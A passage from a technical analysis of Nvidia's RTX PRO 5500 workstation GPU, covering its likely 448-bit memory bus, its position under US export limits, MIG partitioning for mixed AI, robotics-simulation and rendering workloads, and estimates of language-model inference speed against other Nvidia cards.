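Nvidia already uses the first speed in the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition. A speed of 24.96 gigabits a second per line gives, after rounding, both the 1,597 gigabytes a second over 512 lines in Nvidia's datasheet for that card and the RTX PRO 5500's 1,398 over 448. Wccftech's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 4500 Blackwell Server Edition Packs Over 10K Cores* lists 800 gigabytes a second over 256 lines for a smaller server card, the RTX PRO 4500 Server Edition, which is 25 gigabits a second per line. No other GB202 card in the range runs its memory at 26.88 gigabits a second per line.

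Dexter (2026), in *Ядер, как у GeForce RTX 5090, а памяти в 2,5 раза больше*, cites PNY for both the 416-bit bus and a memory speed of 27 gigabits a second. The speed may not be independent support for the narrower bus, because someone could have calculated it by dividing the bandwidth by 416 lines, which gives almost 27. In that case, a wrong bus width would have produced a matching wrong speed.

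The same thing had already happened with another card in this range, the RTX PRO 5000. HotHardware's *NVIDIA RTX Pro 5000 Blackwell GPU With 72GB VRAM Upgrade* gave it a 512-bit bus and concluded from its bandwidth that the memory ran at 21 gigabits a second. NVIDIA's datasheet (2026) lists a 384-bit bus, which gives 28 gigabits a second at the same bandwidth.

To explain PNY's figure, Lilly suggests that either Nvidia combined 3GB and 4GB chips, or PNY made a typing error and the bus is 448 bits wide. The first is arithmetically possible, since twenty 3GB chips and six 4GB chips make 84GB with 26 chips. But three of the controllers would then have 8GB each and the other ten 6GB. A GPU gets its full bandwidth by spreading data evenly over all its controllers, and it could do so only for the first 78GB. The last 6GB would be on three controllers, with a combined bandwidth of about 320 gigabytes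 a second, less than a quarter of the total. Nvidia would have little reason to accept this when fourteen controllers and a single type of chip give the same capacity.

The card divides into two isolated parts, each with 42GB and its own path to memory, which also suggests a 448-bit memory bus. Fourteen controllers, unlike thirteen, split evenly into two groups of seven, and at 6GB per controller each group has exactly 42GB.

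The RTX PRO 6000D is perhaps the best evidence for the RTX PRO 5500's memory layout. It also has 84GB and a reported bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes a second, and a teardown found 28 memory chips. Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090* identifies the two as the only 84GB cards Nvidia has launched. Nvidia is very unlikely to have reached the same capacity and bandwidth with a different layout.

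The RTX PRO 5500 therefore almost certainly has a 448-bit bus. The count of 28 chips is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because a reporter could have calculated it by dividing 84 by 3. The other arguments do not depend on that count. ServerNews also gives 416 bits, presumably taken from PNY. Software that calculates performance from bus width and memory speed should use 448 bits and 25 gigabits a second, although either pair gives nearly the same bandwidth.

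### Computing speed and the export limit

US rules let Nvidia sell a workstation card in China without a license if the card's total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800, which corresponds to 2,400 AI TOPS. The RTX 5090, at 3,352 AI TOPS, is well above the limit, and a card with the same chip configuration and speed would be too.

ServerNews, Dexter and 中华网 list the RTX PRO 5500's main specifications but not its AI TOPS, which Nvidia puts directly below the architecture in its tables for the RTX PRO 5000 and 6000. Without the AI TOPS figure, the card's TPP cannot be calculated directly, but reports about the card's sale in China give an upper limit on it.

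The Tom's Hardware article *China's tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* and TechRadar both call the card export-compliant. The Free Press Journal article *Chinese Tech Firms ByteDance, Alibaba & Tencent Order Over ₹3.3 Lakh Crore* describes it as the most powerful Nvidia product that Chinese companies can legally obtain. If "export-compliant" means that Nvidia needs no export license, the card has a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800 and fewer than 2,400 AI TOPS, which makes its peak AI speed at least 28% lower than the RTX 5090's.

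"Export-compliant" could also mean that Nvidia has a license, or that it notified the government under the procedure for faster gaming and workstation cards. Neither explanation fits very well with Nvidia's decision to develop slower cards. With licenses, it could have offered Chinese companies the 96GB RTX PRO 6000, and a successful notification would have let it keep selling the RTX 5090 in China.

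There are two ways to slow the chip down enough. One is to lower the clock speed of the whole chip. At full speed, each SM performs 8,192 of the 4-bit operations that Nvidia counts as AI TOPS in every clock cycle. This follows from the figures for the RTX PRO 6000:

188 SMs × 2.617 billion cycles × 8,192 operations ≈ 4,030 trillion a second

A card with 170 SMs reaches 2,400 trillion operations per second at 1.72 GHz. The RTX PRO 5500 would have to run 28% slower than the RTX 5090, which runs at up to 2.41 GHz, and its CUDA cores would slow down as much as its tensor cores.

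The other way is to limit only the tensor cores, as Nvidia did in the RTX 5090 D. The 600-watt power rating suggests Nvidia did the same here. A chip uses much less power at a lower clock speed, so a GB202 with 170 SMs at 1.72 GHz should need far less than the RTX 5090's 575 watts. Nvidia could also have combined the two methods, with a smaller reduction in clock speed.

This matters for press descriptions of the card as an RTX 5090 with more memory. Tom's Hardware wrote that it "offers performance comparable to the GeForce RTX 5090", and TechRadar that the two have almost everything that matters for computing in common. Both articles base the comparison on the number of SMs. For rendering and for simulations that mainly use the CUDA cores, they may well be right. For AI, the table shows the most that any workstation card below the limit can do, in trillions of operations a second without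 sparsity:

| Precision | RTX 5090 | Maximum for a card below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 419 | 300 |
| 8 bits | 838 | 600 |
| 4 bits | 1,676 | 1,200 |

A tensor core adds its results to a running total of 16 or 32 bits. The 32-bit total is more accurate, and developers commonly use it in training. Nvidia halves the speed of 16-bit multiplication with a 32-bit total on its gaming cards, but not on the RTX PRO 6000. This limits the RTX 5090 to about 210 trillion of these operations a second. If the RTX PRO 5500 also lacks the restriction, it could be up to 43% faster than the RTX 5090 at this kind of work, even though its highest advertised speed is lower.

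The RTX PRO 5500 has 55% more SMs than the RTX PRO 5000, but because it is limited to 2,400 AI TOPS, it can be at most 16% faster than the 5000, which has 2,064. Memory bandwidth differs by only 4%. On paper, someone who runs AI models gets fairly little from the additional SMs, and the main gain over the 72GB version of the RTX PRO 5000 is another 12GB of memory.

In practice the gap may be larger. Nvidia calculates AI TOPS at the boost clock, the highest speed the chip reaches under favorable conditions, but under sustained heavy work a card often slows down to stay within its power limit. The RTX PRO 5500 can probably stay closer to its peak than the RTX PRO 5000, because its power limit is twice as high and, if Nvidia restricted its tensor cores, each SM has less of this work to do. The export rule counts only the theoretical peak, so Nvidia can improve sustained speed without increasing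 the card's TPP. Independent tests would show how much difference this makes.

Like the RTX PRO 5000, the RTX PRO 5500 depends on the exemption for products not meant for data centers, because the limit for a data-center card with this chip is half as high. Nvidia calls the card a Workstation Edition and markets it for workstations. But a rack-mounted workstation with 600-watt cards and users who connect over a network looks a lot like a server.

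### Memory bandwidth and the reported limit

The card's memory bandwidth is 1,398 gigabytes a second, 0.14% below the limit of 1,400 that news reports have given since August 2025. Nvidia may have chosen the number to stay under that limit, though the closeness alone doesn't prove it.

The exact limit of 1,400 and Nvidia's reason for staying below it are both inferences. Nvidia publishes the card's bandwidth, but its 2025 filing on the license requirement does not give that figure, and its description of the RTX PRO 5500 as a product for rack-mounted workstations does not mention export rules.

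The main reason to think Nvidia chose the slower memory speed deliberately is that it could easily have made the memory faster. The RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition also has 3GB chips on both sides of the board, and it runs them at 28 gigabits a second per line. At that speed, the RTX PRO 5500's bandwidth would be 12% higher, at 1,568 gigabytes a second, which would particularly benefit language models. Nvidia gave up this speed in an expensive card with a 600-watt power limit, while the cheaper RTX PRO 5000 runs its memory at the full 28 gigabits.

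There is also an ordinary explanation for why the bandwidth is so close to 1,400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia uses memory at 25 gigabits a second in its server cards, probably because slower memory produces less heat and is more reliable in crowded machines that run all day. The RTX PRO 5500 is also meant for racks. Fourteen memory controllers are the natural choice for a product between 72GB and 96GB, and at the server speed they give 1,398 gigabytes a second whether or not there is a limit.

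The design's history still makes the export limit the more likely reason. Nvidia first used this combination of capacity and bandwidth in the RTX PRO 6000D, around the time it also reduced the memory bandwidth of its Chinese gaming card. The RTX PRO 5500 seems to have the 6000D's memory system with a slightly less cut-down chip. Nvidia may have had other reasons to keep that memory system, but it would have known that it could lose the Chinese market with a faster one.

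The RTX PRO 6000D was only for China, but a US reseller lists the RTX PRO 5500. If Nvidia makes only one version of the 5500, American buyers will get the same reduced memory speed and tensor core limit as buyers in China.

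## Dividing one card between AI, robotics simulation and rendering

Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides one GPU into isolated instances, which programs use as if they were separate, smaller GPUs. It can divide the RTX PRO 5500 into two instances with 42GB of memory each, so a team can run an AI model on one and a robot simulation on the other. The RTX PRO 6000 divides into up to four. Whether this works better than having jobs take turns on the whole card depends on how much memory each job needs and whether the jobs have to run at the same time.

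### How MIG divides the chip

An administrator first stops every program that is using the card's driver and turns on MIG mode. The next step is to choose a profile, which is one of the instance sizes that Nvidia permits, and create an instance from it. Each instance gets its own:

- SMs
- memory controllers, with the memory chips attached to them
- section of the L2 cache
- copy engines, which move data to and from the computer's main memory

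Some profiles also include video encoders and decoders. According to Nvidia's *Supported MIG Profiles*, half of an RTX PRO 6000 can have two of the card's four encoders and two of its four decoders, and a quarter can have one of each.

The table shows what each instance gets when each card is divided equally. The 36GB instance size comes from ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA RTX Pro 5000 Blackwell with 72GB Out*, and the bandwidth figures assume that each instance's bandwidth is proportional to its memory.

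| Card | Instances | SMs in each, about | Memory in each | Bandwidth of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 5500 | 2 | 85 | 42GB | 699 GB/s |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 2 | 94 | 48GB | 896 GB/s |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 4 | 47 | 24GB | 448 GB/s |
| RTX PRO 5000, 72GB | 2 | 55 | 36GB | 672 GB/s |

Half of an RTX PRO 5500 is roughly equivalent to an RTX PRO 4500 Server Edition, a smaller card with a little over 10,000 CUDA cores, but has 10GB more memory and somewhat less bandwidth.

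The actual number of SMs may be slightly lower, because MIG can leave some unused. Nvidia's older A100 has 108 SMs, but in MIG mode it has seven slices of 14, or 98 in total, according to the figures in Red Hat's *MIG (Multi-Instance GPU)*.

Before a program can run, the administrator also has to create a compute instance inside the GPU instance. One compute instance usually fills the whole GPU instance. The administrator can instead create several, each with its own SMs, but Nvidia notes that they share the GPU instance's memory and other hardware. This arrangement suits programs from one user better than programs from users who need protection from each other.

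Nvidia advertises up to two instances on its product page for the RTX PRO 5000, but its list of profiles for the 48GB version includes quarter-size instances of 12GB and allows only one half-size instance, which has no video engines. The list does not include the RTX PRO 5500, which has three encoders and three decoders. These do not divide evenly between two users, so a buyer who needs video in both halves should check how Nvidia assigns them.

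### What the isolation covers

Each instance has its own path through the whole memory system, according to Nvidia's introduction to MIG. A program in one instance cannot read the other instance's memory, push its data out of the cache or take its bandwidth. If a program crashes in one instance, the other keeps running.

The two instances still share the card's power supply, cooling, driver and connection to the computer, so a hardware failure stops both. A heavy job in one instance could also make the card lower its clock speed to stay within 600 watts, which would slow the other a little.

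Isolation also prevents users from borrowing each other's unused memory. If a program in one 42GB instance needs 45GB, it runs out of memory even when the other instance is empty. Instances on different cards cannot exchange data directly. AWS warns that NCCL, the Nvidia library that most AI software uses to coordinate several GPUs, does not work with MIG. A company that wants to spread a large model over four cards therefore has to leave all four undivided.

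Using MIG on the RTX PRO 5000 also disables the card's display outputs, because the administrator first has to switch the card from graphics mode to compute mode, according to a reply in *MIG support on RTX 5000 Pro Blackwell*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. This hardly matters in a server room, where nobody plugs in a monitor. In another thread, *RTX PRO 5000 Blackwell 72GB*, a user followed the same steps with two cards in one system. They worked on the 48GB card, but Nvidia's tool rejected the 72GB card as unsupported. One report is not much evidence of a general fault, but it is a reason to test MIG on a new model such as the RTX PRO 5500 before relying on it.

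### Time-slicing and virtual GPUs

Without MIG, programs can share a GPU by time-slicing. The GPU runs one program for a few milliseconds, then the next, and each has all the SMs during its turn. The programs also share the same memory, so if one fills it, the others may fail when they try to allocate more. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running software on groups of machines. Its documentation page *MIG (Multi-Instance GPU)* recommends MIG for people who need predictable, isolated resources.

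When one user is idle, time-slicing lets the other use the whole chip, while MIG leaves the idle user's SMs unused until the administrator changes the division. But time-slicing wastes capacity when a job is too small to keep all 170 SMs busy, because nobody else can use the spare ones during its turn.

Nvidia compared MIG with time-slicing by running four copies of the game *Cyberpunk 2077* on an RTX PRO 6000. Each ran at 1920 × 1080 with maximum settings, a light load for such a large GPU. MIG was up to 60% faster, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Delivers Promise of Neural Rendering Gaming With Blackwell RTX Demos*. Nvidia chose a workload that suits MIG, and the advantage should shrink or disappear when a single job can use the whole GPU.

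Nvidia's virtual GPU software (vGPU) shares a card between virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own operating systems. Each virtual machine gets a fixed amount of GPU memory. The machines can take turns on the SMs, or each can have its own MIG instance. Several machines can also take turns within one instance, as Nvidia's *MIG-Backed vGPU* describes. This lets a single RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition support up to 48 people, according to an Nvidia post about game studios. Each person then gets 2GB, which is enough for office software and simple 3D work but not for a modern language model.

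| Method | Memory | SMs | When one user is idle | Paid Nvidia license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | shared | users take turns | others get more time | no |
| MIG | separate | separate | the idle share goes unused | no |
| vGPU with time-slicing | fixed amount each | users take turns | others can get more time, but not more memory | yes |
| vGPU with MIG | separate | separate | the idle share goes unused | yes |

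For AI and other computing on vGPU, a company needs an Nvidia AI Enterprise license, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Architecture vGPU Types*. Virtual workstations for designers need an RTX Virtual Workstation license instead. Nvidia's announcement of the first vGPU release for these cards concerned the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, so it is worth confirming that the software supports the RTX PRO 5500 before buying licenses. A company can also avoid vGPU by giving one virtual machine the whole card.

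### Graphics work inside an instance

Older MIG cards run only computing jobs in their instances, not programs that draw through a graphics interface such as OpenGL or Vulkan. According to Nvidia, the RTX PRO 6000 was the first MIG card that could run both. Gupte describes running AI and graphics on it at the same time in four 24GB instances. To run graphics in an instance, the administrator has to choose a profile whose name ends in "+gfx".

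It is less certain whether the RTX PRO 5500 supports graphics in an instance. The card has the same GB202 chip as the RTX PRO 6000, so the hardware should be capable of it, but Nvidia's *Deployment Considerations* names only the RTX PRO 6000 as an exception. The list of profiles for the 48GB RTX PRO 5000, which also uses GB202, includes graphics, though only for a single quarter-size instance or the whole card. If Nvidia treats the RTX PRO 5500 the same way, neither 42GB half will run a 3D design program.

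Ray tracing may also be a problem. In a comment on Nvidia's post about vGPU 19, an RTX PRO 6000 user wrote that most applications worked in a "+gfx" instance, but that some of Vulkan's ray-tracing functions did not seem to be available. Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robotics simulator, depends on ray tracing through Vulkan, so it might not run in an instance at all.

Some rendering software does not use the graphics interfaces. Cycles, the renderer in the 3D program Blender, can do all its calculations through CUDA, as AI programs do, so it should run in an ordinary MIG instance. However, rendering through CUDA does not use the ray-tracing hardware and takes longer.

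### Rack-mounted workstations

Putting workstations in a server room keeps their noise and heat away from people's desks. Confidential designs and training data stay on machines behind a locked door, and an engineer in another city can use a card after a local colleague has gone home.

How people connect depends on their work. Someone who only asks a language model questions needs a web page. Someone who renders or trains models can submit a job to a queue and collect the result later. A designer needs the machine's desktop. A remote-display program captures it, compresses it as video using the card's encoders, and sends it over the network, while the designer's mouse movements and keystrokes go back to the machine. In a MIG instance without an encoder, the CPU compresses the video, which is slower.

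Nvidia also applies this idea to servers. insideHPC's *NVIDIA Announces RTX PRO Servers With Blackwell* (2025) describes 2U (3.5-inch-high) machines from Cisco, Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro with the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition. Digital Engineering 24/7 reports that the wider family includes models with two, four or eight cards.

A 600-watt workstation card is harder to fit into a rack than a 300-watt one. According to PNY, the RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition is 5.4 inches tall and the 300-watt Max-Q edition is 4.4 inches tall. If the RTX PRO 5500 is as tall as the Workstation Edition, it can stand upright only in a case of 4U (7 inches) or more, because 3U is 5.25 inches. In a shorter case, it has to lie on its side.

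Cooling one such card takes about 33 liters of air a second if the air may warm by 15°C. A machine with four cards, processors and fans might draw 3,000 watts and need five times as much air. The room's air conditioning has to remove the same 3,000 watts. Many older server rooms supply perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 watts to each rack, enough for one to three of these machines, even if the rack has space for more. Liquid cooling allows slower, quieter fans, but the same heat still has to be removed from the building.

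Electricity is a small part of the cost. A card that runs at 600 watts all year uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours, which costs roughly $800 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### Robotics simulation

Developers train and test robots in simulation because a simulated robot can fall thousands of times without damage. Isaac Sim repeats a cycle of three calculations, each of which uses a different part of the GPU.

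1. The physics engine works out how the robot and the objects around it move during a short step, often a hundredth of a second or less. It calculates the forces in the joints and finds out which surfaces touch. This is ordinary arithmetic for the CUDA cores.
2. The simulator produces what the robot's sensors would measure. For a camera or a laser scanner, it follows rays of light through the scene and finds the first surface each one hits. The ray-tracing cores do this.
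3. A neural network takes the sensor data and chooses the robot's next movement, which is work for the tensor cores. They also clean up the camera images, which are grainy because the simulator traces only a few rays for each pixel.

A scene may contain millions of triangles, and testing every ray against every triangle would take too long, so the software sorts the triangles into boxes within boxes. If a ray misses a large box, it misses everything inside. If each box divides in two, a million triangles need about 20 levels of boxes. Ray-tracing cores help with this search because they have circuits for testing rays against boxes and triangles. The RTX PRO 5500 has 170 of these cores, one in each SM.

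Nvidia's data-center chips for AI, including the A100, H100 and H200, have no ray-tracing cores, and Nvidia does not support Isaac Sim, its robotics simulator, on the A100 or H100. An RTX PRO card can therefore be the better choice for a robotics company, even when a data-center chip is available. Not every simulator needs ray tracing, though. Developers can use MuJoCo, a physics simulator that Google DeepMind maintains, to train a robot to walk from the positions and speeds of its joints, without camera images.

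Memory limits how many robots can practice at once. Developers often simulate thousands of copies of a robot in parallel, each in its own small world. If 4,096 robots each have a 640 × 480-pixel camera, and the simulator stores 16 bytes of color, depth and other data for each pixel, one set of images takes 20GB. That fits in a 42GB instance along with a modest neural network. With two cameras per robot, the images alone take 40GB, so the developer needs the whole card or fewer robots.

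The card is much less suitable for simulations that need 64-bit numbers, such as some calculations of airflow or structural strength, because its GB202 chip performs 64-bit arithmetic at 1/64 of its 32-bit speed. Robotics simulators mostly use 32-bit numbers, so this doesn't affect them much.

### Rendering

Rendering turns a description of a 3D scene into a picture. For film-quality images, the software follows many paths of light for every pixel. A path that starts at the camera may bounce off a wall, pass through a window and end on a building outside the picture. The renderer cannot predict which objects a path will hit, so it needs fast access to all of them.

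The scene should fit in the card's own memory, because the RTX PRO 5500 reads that memory about 22 times as fast as the computer's main memory. Some renderers save memory by loading only the parts of each surface image they need, at the detail they need. This works less well for the scene's shapes, since a ray can hit any of them.

A surface image, or texture, with 8,192 × 8,192 pixels and 4 bytes per pixel takes 268MB without compression, so 150 of them take 40GB. A detailed scene may need another 20GB for its shapes and the bounding boxes that speed up ray tracing. The total of 60GB is too much for an RTX 5090 or a 48GB RTX PRO 5000 but leaves 24GB free on an RTX PRO 5500.

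Without NVLink, each card normally needs its own copy of the scene, so adding smaller cards does not make room for a larger scene. Four RTX 5090s can render four frames at once, but each scene must still fit in 32GB. If it does, they will finish the frames far sooner than one RTX PRO 5500.

Extra memory also doesn't speed up a scene that already fits in it. For this reason, CG Channel expected the 72GB RTX PRO 5000 to perform much like the 48GB version in graphics software.

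At the 2025 launch, Nvidia said the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition renders twice as fast as the L40S, its previous data-center card for graphics, and generates video from text 3.3 times as fast, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Blackwell RTX Pro To Supercharge AI Workstations, Servers And Laptops*. The newer card has only 32% more SMs, so most of the rendering gain has to come from faster ray-tracing cores, memory and clock speeds. At the same clock speed, an RTX PRO 5500 should render about 10% more slowly than an RTX PRO 6000, in line with its lower SM count. Any export limit on its tensor cores should make little difference to rendering, except when a neural network cleans up the image.

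### A model server by day and a render by night

Suppose a design team has one RTX PRO 5500. During the day, its staff use a language model that takes 30GB. At night, the team renders an animation whose scene takes 60GB.

The two jobs need 90GB together and the card has 84GB, so they can't run at the same time under any sharing method. Time-slicing doesn't help because a program's data stays in memory between turns. MIG doesn't help because the render needs 60GB, which does not fit in a 42GB instance.

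The simplest solution is to leave the card undivided and run the jobs one after the other. In the evening, a script stops the model and starts the render. In the morning, it stops the render after the current frame and reloads the model. Reading 30GB from a fast solid-state drive takes about four seconds, and starting the software takes perhaps a minute more. The team needs no vGPU license, and each job has all the SMs and bandwidth while it runs.

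MIG becomes useful if someone else needs the card during the day, for example to train a robot controller that takes 35GB. The language model then runs in one 42GB instance, with 12GB left for the text it is processing, and the training runs in the other. Neither can slow the other down much or make it run out of memory. However, the model gets only half the card's bandwidth, even when the other instance is idle.

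In the evening, the script has to stop both programs, remove the compute instances and then the GPU instances, and turn off MIG mode. Nvidia recommends a similar routine, with seven small instances for inference by day and a single large instance for training at night. PNY's *Multi-Instance GPU* repeats the figure of seven instances when describing the RTX PRO 6000, which allows only four.

If the language model has to stay available overnight, the team could reduce it from 8 bits per parameter to 4, which would shrink it to about 15GB. Both jobs would then fit on the undivided card with 9GB to spare. They would have to take turns on the SMs, so the render would slow down whenever someone queried the model, but queries may be rare enough at night for this not to matter. A 96GB RTX PRO 6000 could barely hold both jobs without shrinking the model, and MIG would not help there either because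 its largest instance short of the whole card has 48GB.

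## Running language models on 84GB of GDDR7

An RTX PRO 5500 can hold a language model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each and generate about 20 tokens a second for one user, which is faster than most people read. A token is usually a word or part of one.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the GPU processes all the tokens of the prompt together. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token, or 1,120 trillion for a prompt of 8,000 tokens. A workstation card below the US export limit can do at most 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so prefill takes at least 1.9 seconds. Computing speed limits this phase, since reading the parameters from memory takes only 0.05 seconds because one reading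 serves the whole prompt.

In the second phase, called decoding, the model produces its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the previous ones, so the GPU must finish one before starting the next, and it rereads all the parameters for each one. Reading them still takes 0.05 seconds, but the arithmetic for a single token takes about 0.0002 seconds, so the tensor cores are idle more than 99% of the time. Faster tensor cores would make almost no difference to decoding speed.

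The GPU also has to store data about the conversation. For every token, each layer of the model calculates a "key", which it uses to determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and a "value", which holds the information to pass on to them. The GPU keeps both in the KV cache so that it does not have to recalculate them. The cache grows with every token, and the GPU reads it at every step along with the parameters.

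### A 70-billion-parameter model on one card

At 8 bits, the parameters take 70GB and leave 14GB for the KV cache. (Card makers count a gigabyte of memory as 2³⁰ bytes, so the card really holds about 90 billion bytes, but the software that runs the model needs a few billion for itself. The two roughly cancel out.)

The maximum speed for one user is the bandwidth divided by the amount of data the GPU reads per token:

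- 8 bits: 1,398 ÷ 70 ≈ 20 tokens a second
- 4 bits: 1,398 ÷ 35 ≈ 40 tokens a second

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B is a typical dense model, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. At 8 bits per parameter, its weights take up 70GB, leaving 14GB for the cache. At 16 bits, the cache takes about 0.33MB per token, so 14GB holds about 43,000 tokens, or roughly 32,000 English words. When the cache is full, the GPU reads all 84GB for each new token, and the speed drops to about 17 tokens a second.

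Speculative decoding can produce more than one token each time the GPU reads the large model's weights from memory. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Checking the extra tokens adds little time because the tensor cores are otherwise mostly idle. The speedup depends on how many predictions are correct.

### Several users at once

Batching, or serving several users together, is the main way to make better use of the card. The GPU reads the parameters once per step and produces a token for every user. But each user needs a separate KV cache, so memory limits the number of users.

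The table shows how many users with 4,000 tokens each could share Llama 3.1 70B, and the most tokens a second they could get in total.

| Card | Users at 8 bits | Total tokens/s | Users at 4 bits | Total tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 5000, 72GB | 1 | 19 | 28 | 525 |
| RTX PRO 5500, 84GB | 10 | 168 | 37 | 620 |
| RTX PRO 6000, 96GB | 19 | 360 | 46 | 860 |

The extra 12GB over the RTX PRO 5000 makes a large difference for a model whose parameters, stored at 8 bits, nearly fill that card's 72GB. It matters much less if the same model is stored at 4 bits. The size of the particular model is therefore a better guide for buyers than the percentage difference in memory.

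The export limit on computing speed mainly lengthens the wait before an answer begins. It hardly slows decoding, because the GPU would need to work on about 215 users' tokens at once before the arithmetic took as long as reading the parameters, and the cache would run out of space long before that.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides most of their parameters into groups called experts. For each token, a small network in every layer selects a few experts. The card has to hold all the experts, since the next token may need different ones, but it reads only the selected ones. These models therefore suit a card with plenty of memory and modest bandwidth.

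Mistral Small 4, released in March 2026, has 119 billion parameters and uses 6.5 billion for each token. In Nvidia's 4-bit format, which takes 4.5 bits per parameter including the scaling factors, the whole model needs about 67GB, leaving 17GB for the cache. The GPU reads about 3.7GB per token, so one user could get up to 380 tokens a second, compared with 21 for a dense model of the same size.

The true limit is usually lower because developers often leave part of a model at higher precision. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b stores its experts at about 4 bits per parameter and the rest at 16. The 5.1 billion parameters it uses per token take up about 5GB, which lowers the limit to 280 tokens a second.

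Batching also works less well at first, because different users' tokens need different experts. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) estimates that two large Qwen models use between 27% and 97% of their experts at each step with 14 to 131 requests in progress. On a busy server, the GPU therefore reads nearly the whole model at each step. Each user of Mistral Small 4 would then get around 20 tokens a second instead of hundreds.

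The next table uses the file sizes that Yang and Armour list, in GiB (2³⁰ bytes). It gives the smallest number of cards that can hold the parameters, not counting memory for the cache.

| Model and release date | Parameters, total / used per token | Precision | Size | RTX PRO 5500s | RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, August 2026 | 27 billion, dense | 16 bits | 51.8 GiB | 1 | 2 |
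| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, April 2026 | 35 / 3 billion | 16 bits | 67.0 GiB | 1 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | 117 / 5.1 billion | mostly 4 bits | 60.8 GiB | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, April 2026 | 284 / 13 billion | 4 and 8 bits | 148.7 GiB | 2 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, August 2026 | 180 / 6 billion | 8 bits | 172.8 GiB | 3 | 6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, August 2026 | 320 / 18 billion | 8 bits | 305.8 GiB | 4 | 10 |

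### Models too large for the RTX 5090

The RTX 5090 has 28% more memory bandwidth than the RTX PRO 5500, so it generates text faster with any model that fits in its 32GB of memory. A 70-billion-parameter model does not fit, because its parameters take 35GB even at 4 bits each, and about 42GB in a common 4-bit format that averages nearly 5 bits per parameter.

The computer can keep the remaining 12GB or so of the file in main memory, but then the GPU has to fetch that part for every token at 64 gigabytes a second. Each fetch takes 0.19 seconds, which limits the speed to about 5 tokens a second. Letting the CPU calculate the remaining layers may be somewhat faster. The RTX PRO 5500 could reach 33 tokens a second with the same file.

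Exxact, a workstation builder, tested a 70-billion-parameter model on the RTX PRO 4500, which also has 32GB. One card produced about 8.6 tokens a second and two produced 20.4. A model that doesn't fit in GPU memory can run far more slowly even with a much faster connection to main memory. Yang and Armour ran two models too large for the memory of a GH200, a data-center chip with a fast link to its CPU. They got 4% to 22% of the speed they would have expected if the models had fit.

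Two RTX 5090s can hold the 42GB model file, and together they have far more bandwidth than one RTX PRO 5500. The 8-bit version of the model needs three 5090s.

### Comparison with data-center chips

The computing speeds in this table are peak rates for 8-bit numbers, in trillions of operations a second without sparsity. The link speeds count both directions. The last column gives the limit for one user running a dense 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits.

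| GPU | Memory | Bandwidth | Computing speed | Link to other GPUs | Tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32GB | 1,792 GB/s | 838 | PCIe, 128 GB/s | does not fit |
| RTX PRO 5500 | 84GB | 1,398 GB/s | at most 600 | PCIe, 128 GB/s | 20 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96GB | 1,792 GB/s | 1,008 | PCIe, 128 GB/s | 26 |
| H20 | 96GB | 4,000 GB/s | 296 | NVLink, 900 GB/s | 57 |
| H200 | 141GB | 4,800 GB/s | 1,979 | NVLink, 900 GB/s | 69 |
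| B300 | 288GB | 8,000 GB/s | about 4,500 | NVLink, 1,800 GB/s | 114 |

The H20, which Nvidia also designed to comply with US export limits, has nearly three times the RTX PRO 5500's bandwidth but perhaps half its computing speed. With an 8,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the H20 would need about 13 seconds at peak speed and the RTX PRO 5500 about 28. With a 30,000-token document and a 100-token answer, the H20 would need about 16 seconds and the RTX PRO 5500 about 13, if it runs close to the export limit. The H20 is therefore better for chatbots and models that reason at length, which produce many tokens, while the RTX PRO 5500 is better for searching or classifying long documents.

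The H200 is better at both phases. It has more than three times the RTX PRO 5500's bandwidth and computing speed, and after loading the same 70GB model it has 71GB left for users' caches, five times as much.

The advantage of high-bandwidth memory may be smaller in practice than these figures imply. Yang and Armour ran the same models on an RTX PRO 6000 and a GH200, which has 96GB of high-bandwidth memory and more than twice the bandwidth. When serving many requests at once, the GH200 used 23% to 39% less energy, mainly because it finished sooner. This suggests it was roughly 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast.

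### Splitting a model across several cards

Four RTX PRO 5500s have 336GB of memory and a combined bandwidth of 5,592 gigabytes a second, more of both than an H200 has. But without NVLink they have to exchange data over PCI Express (PCIe), at about 64 gigabytes a second in each direction. How much this matters depends on how the software divides the work among the cards.

If the whole model fits on one card, each card can run its own copy and serve different users. The cards don't exchange data, so four cards serve four times as many people as one.

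Pipeline parallelism splits a larger model by layers across several cards. The first card runs the first layers and passes its result to the next card. For Llama 3.1 70B, this result is 8,192 numbers per token, or about 16 kilobytes at 16 bits, which PCIe transfers almost instantly. The cards take turns on each token, so a second card adds memory but does not speed up a single user's answer. With several groups of users, the cards can work on different groups at the same time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash would fit on two RTX PRO 5500s this way, with about 19 GiB left for the cache, and one user could get at most about 190 tokens a second.

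Tensor parallelism splits every layer across the cards, so they all work on the same token at once. Each card reads only its share of the parameters, but the cards must combine their results twice per layer, or 160 times per token in an 80-layer model.

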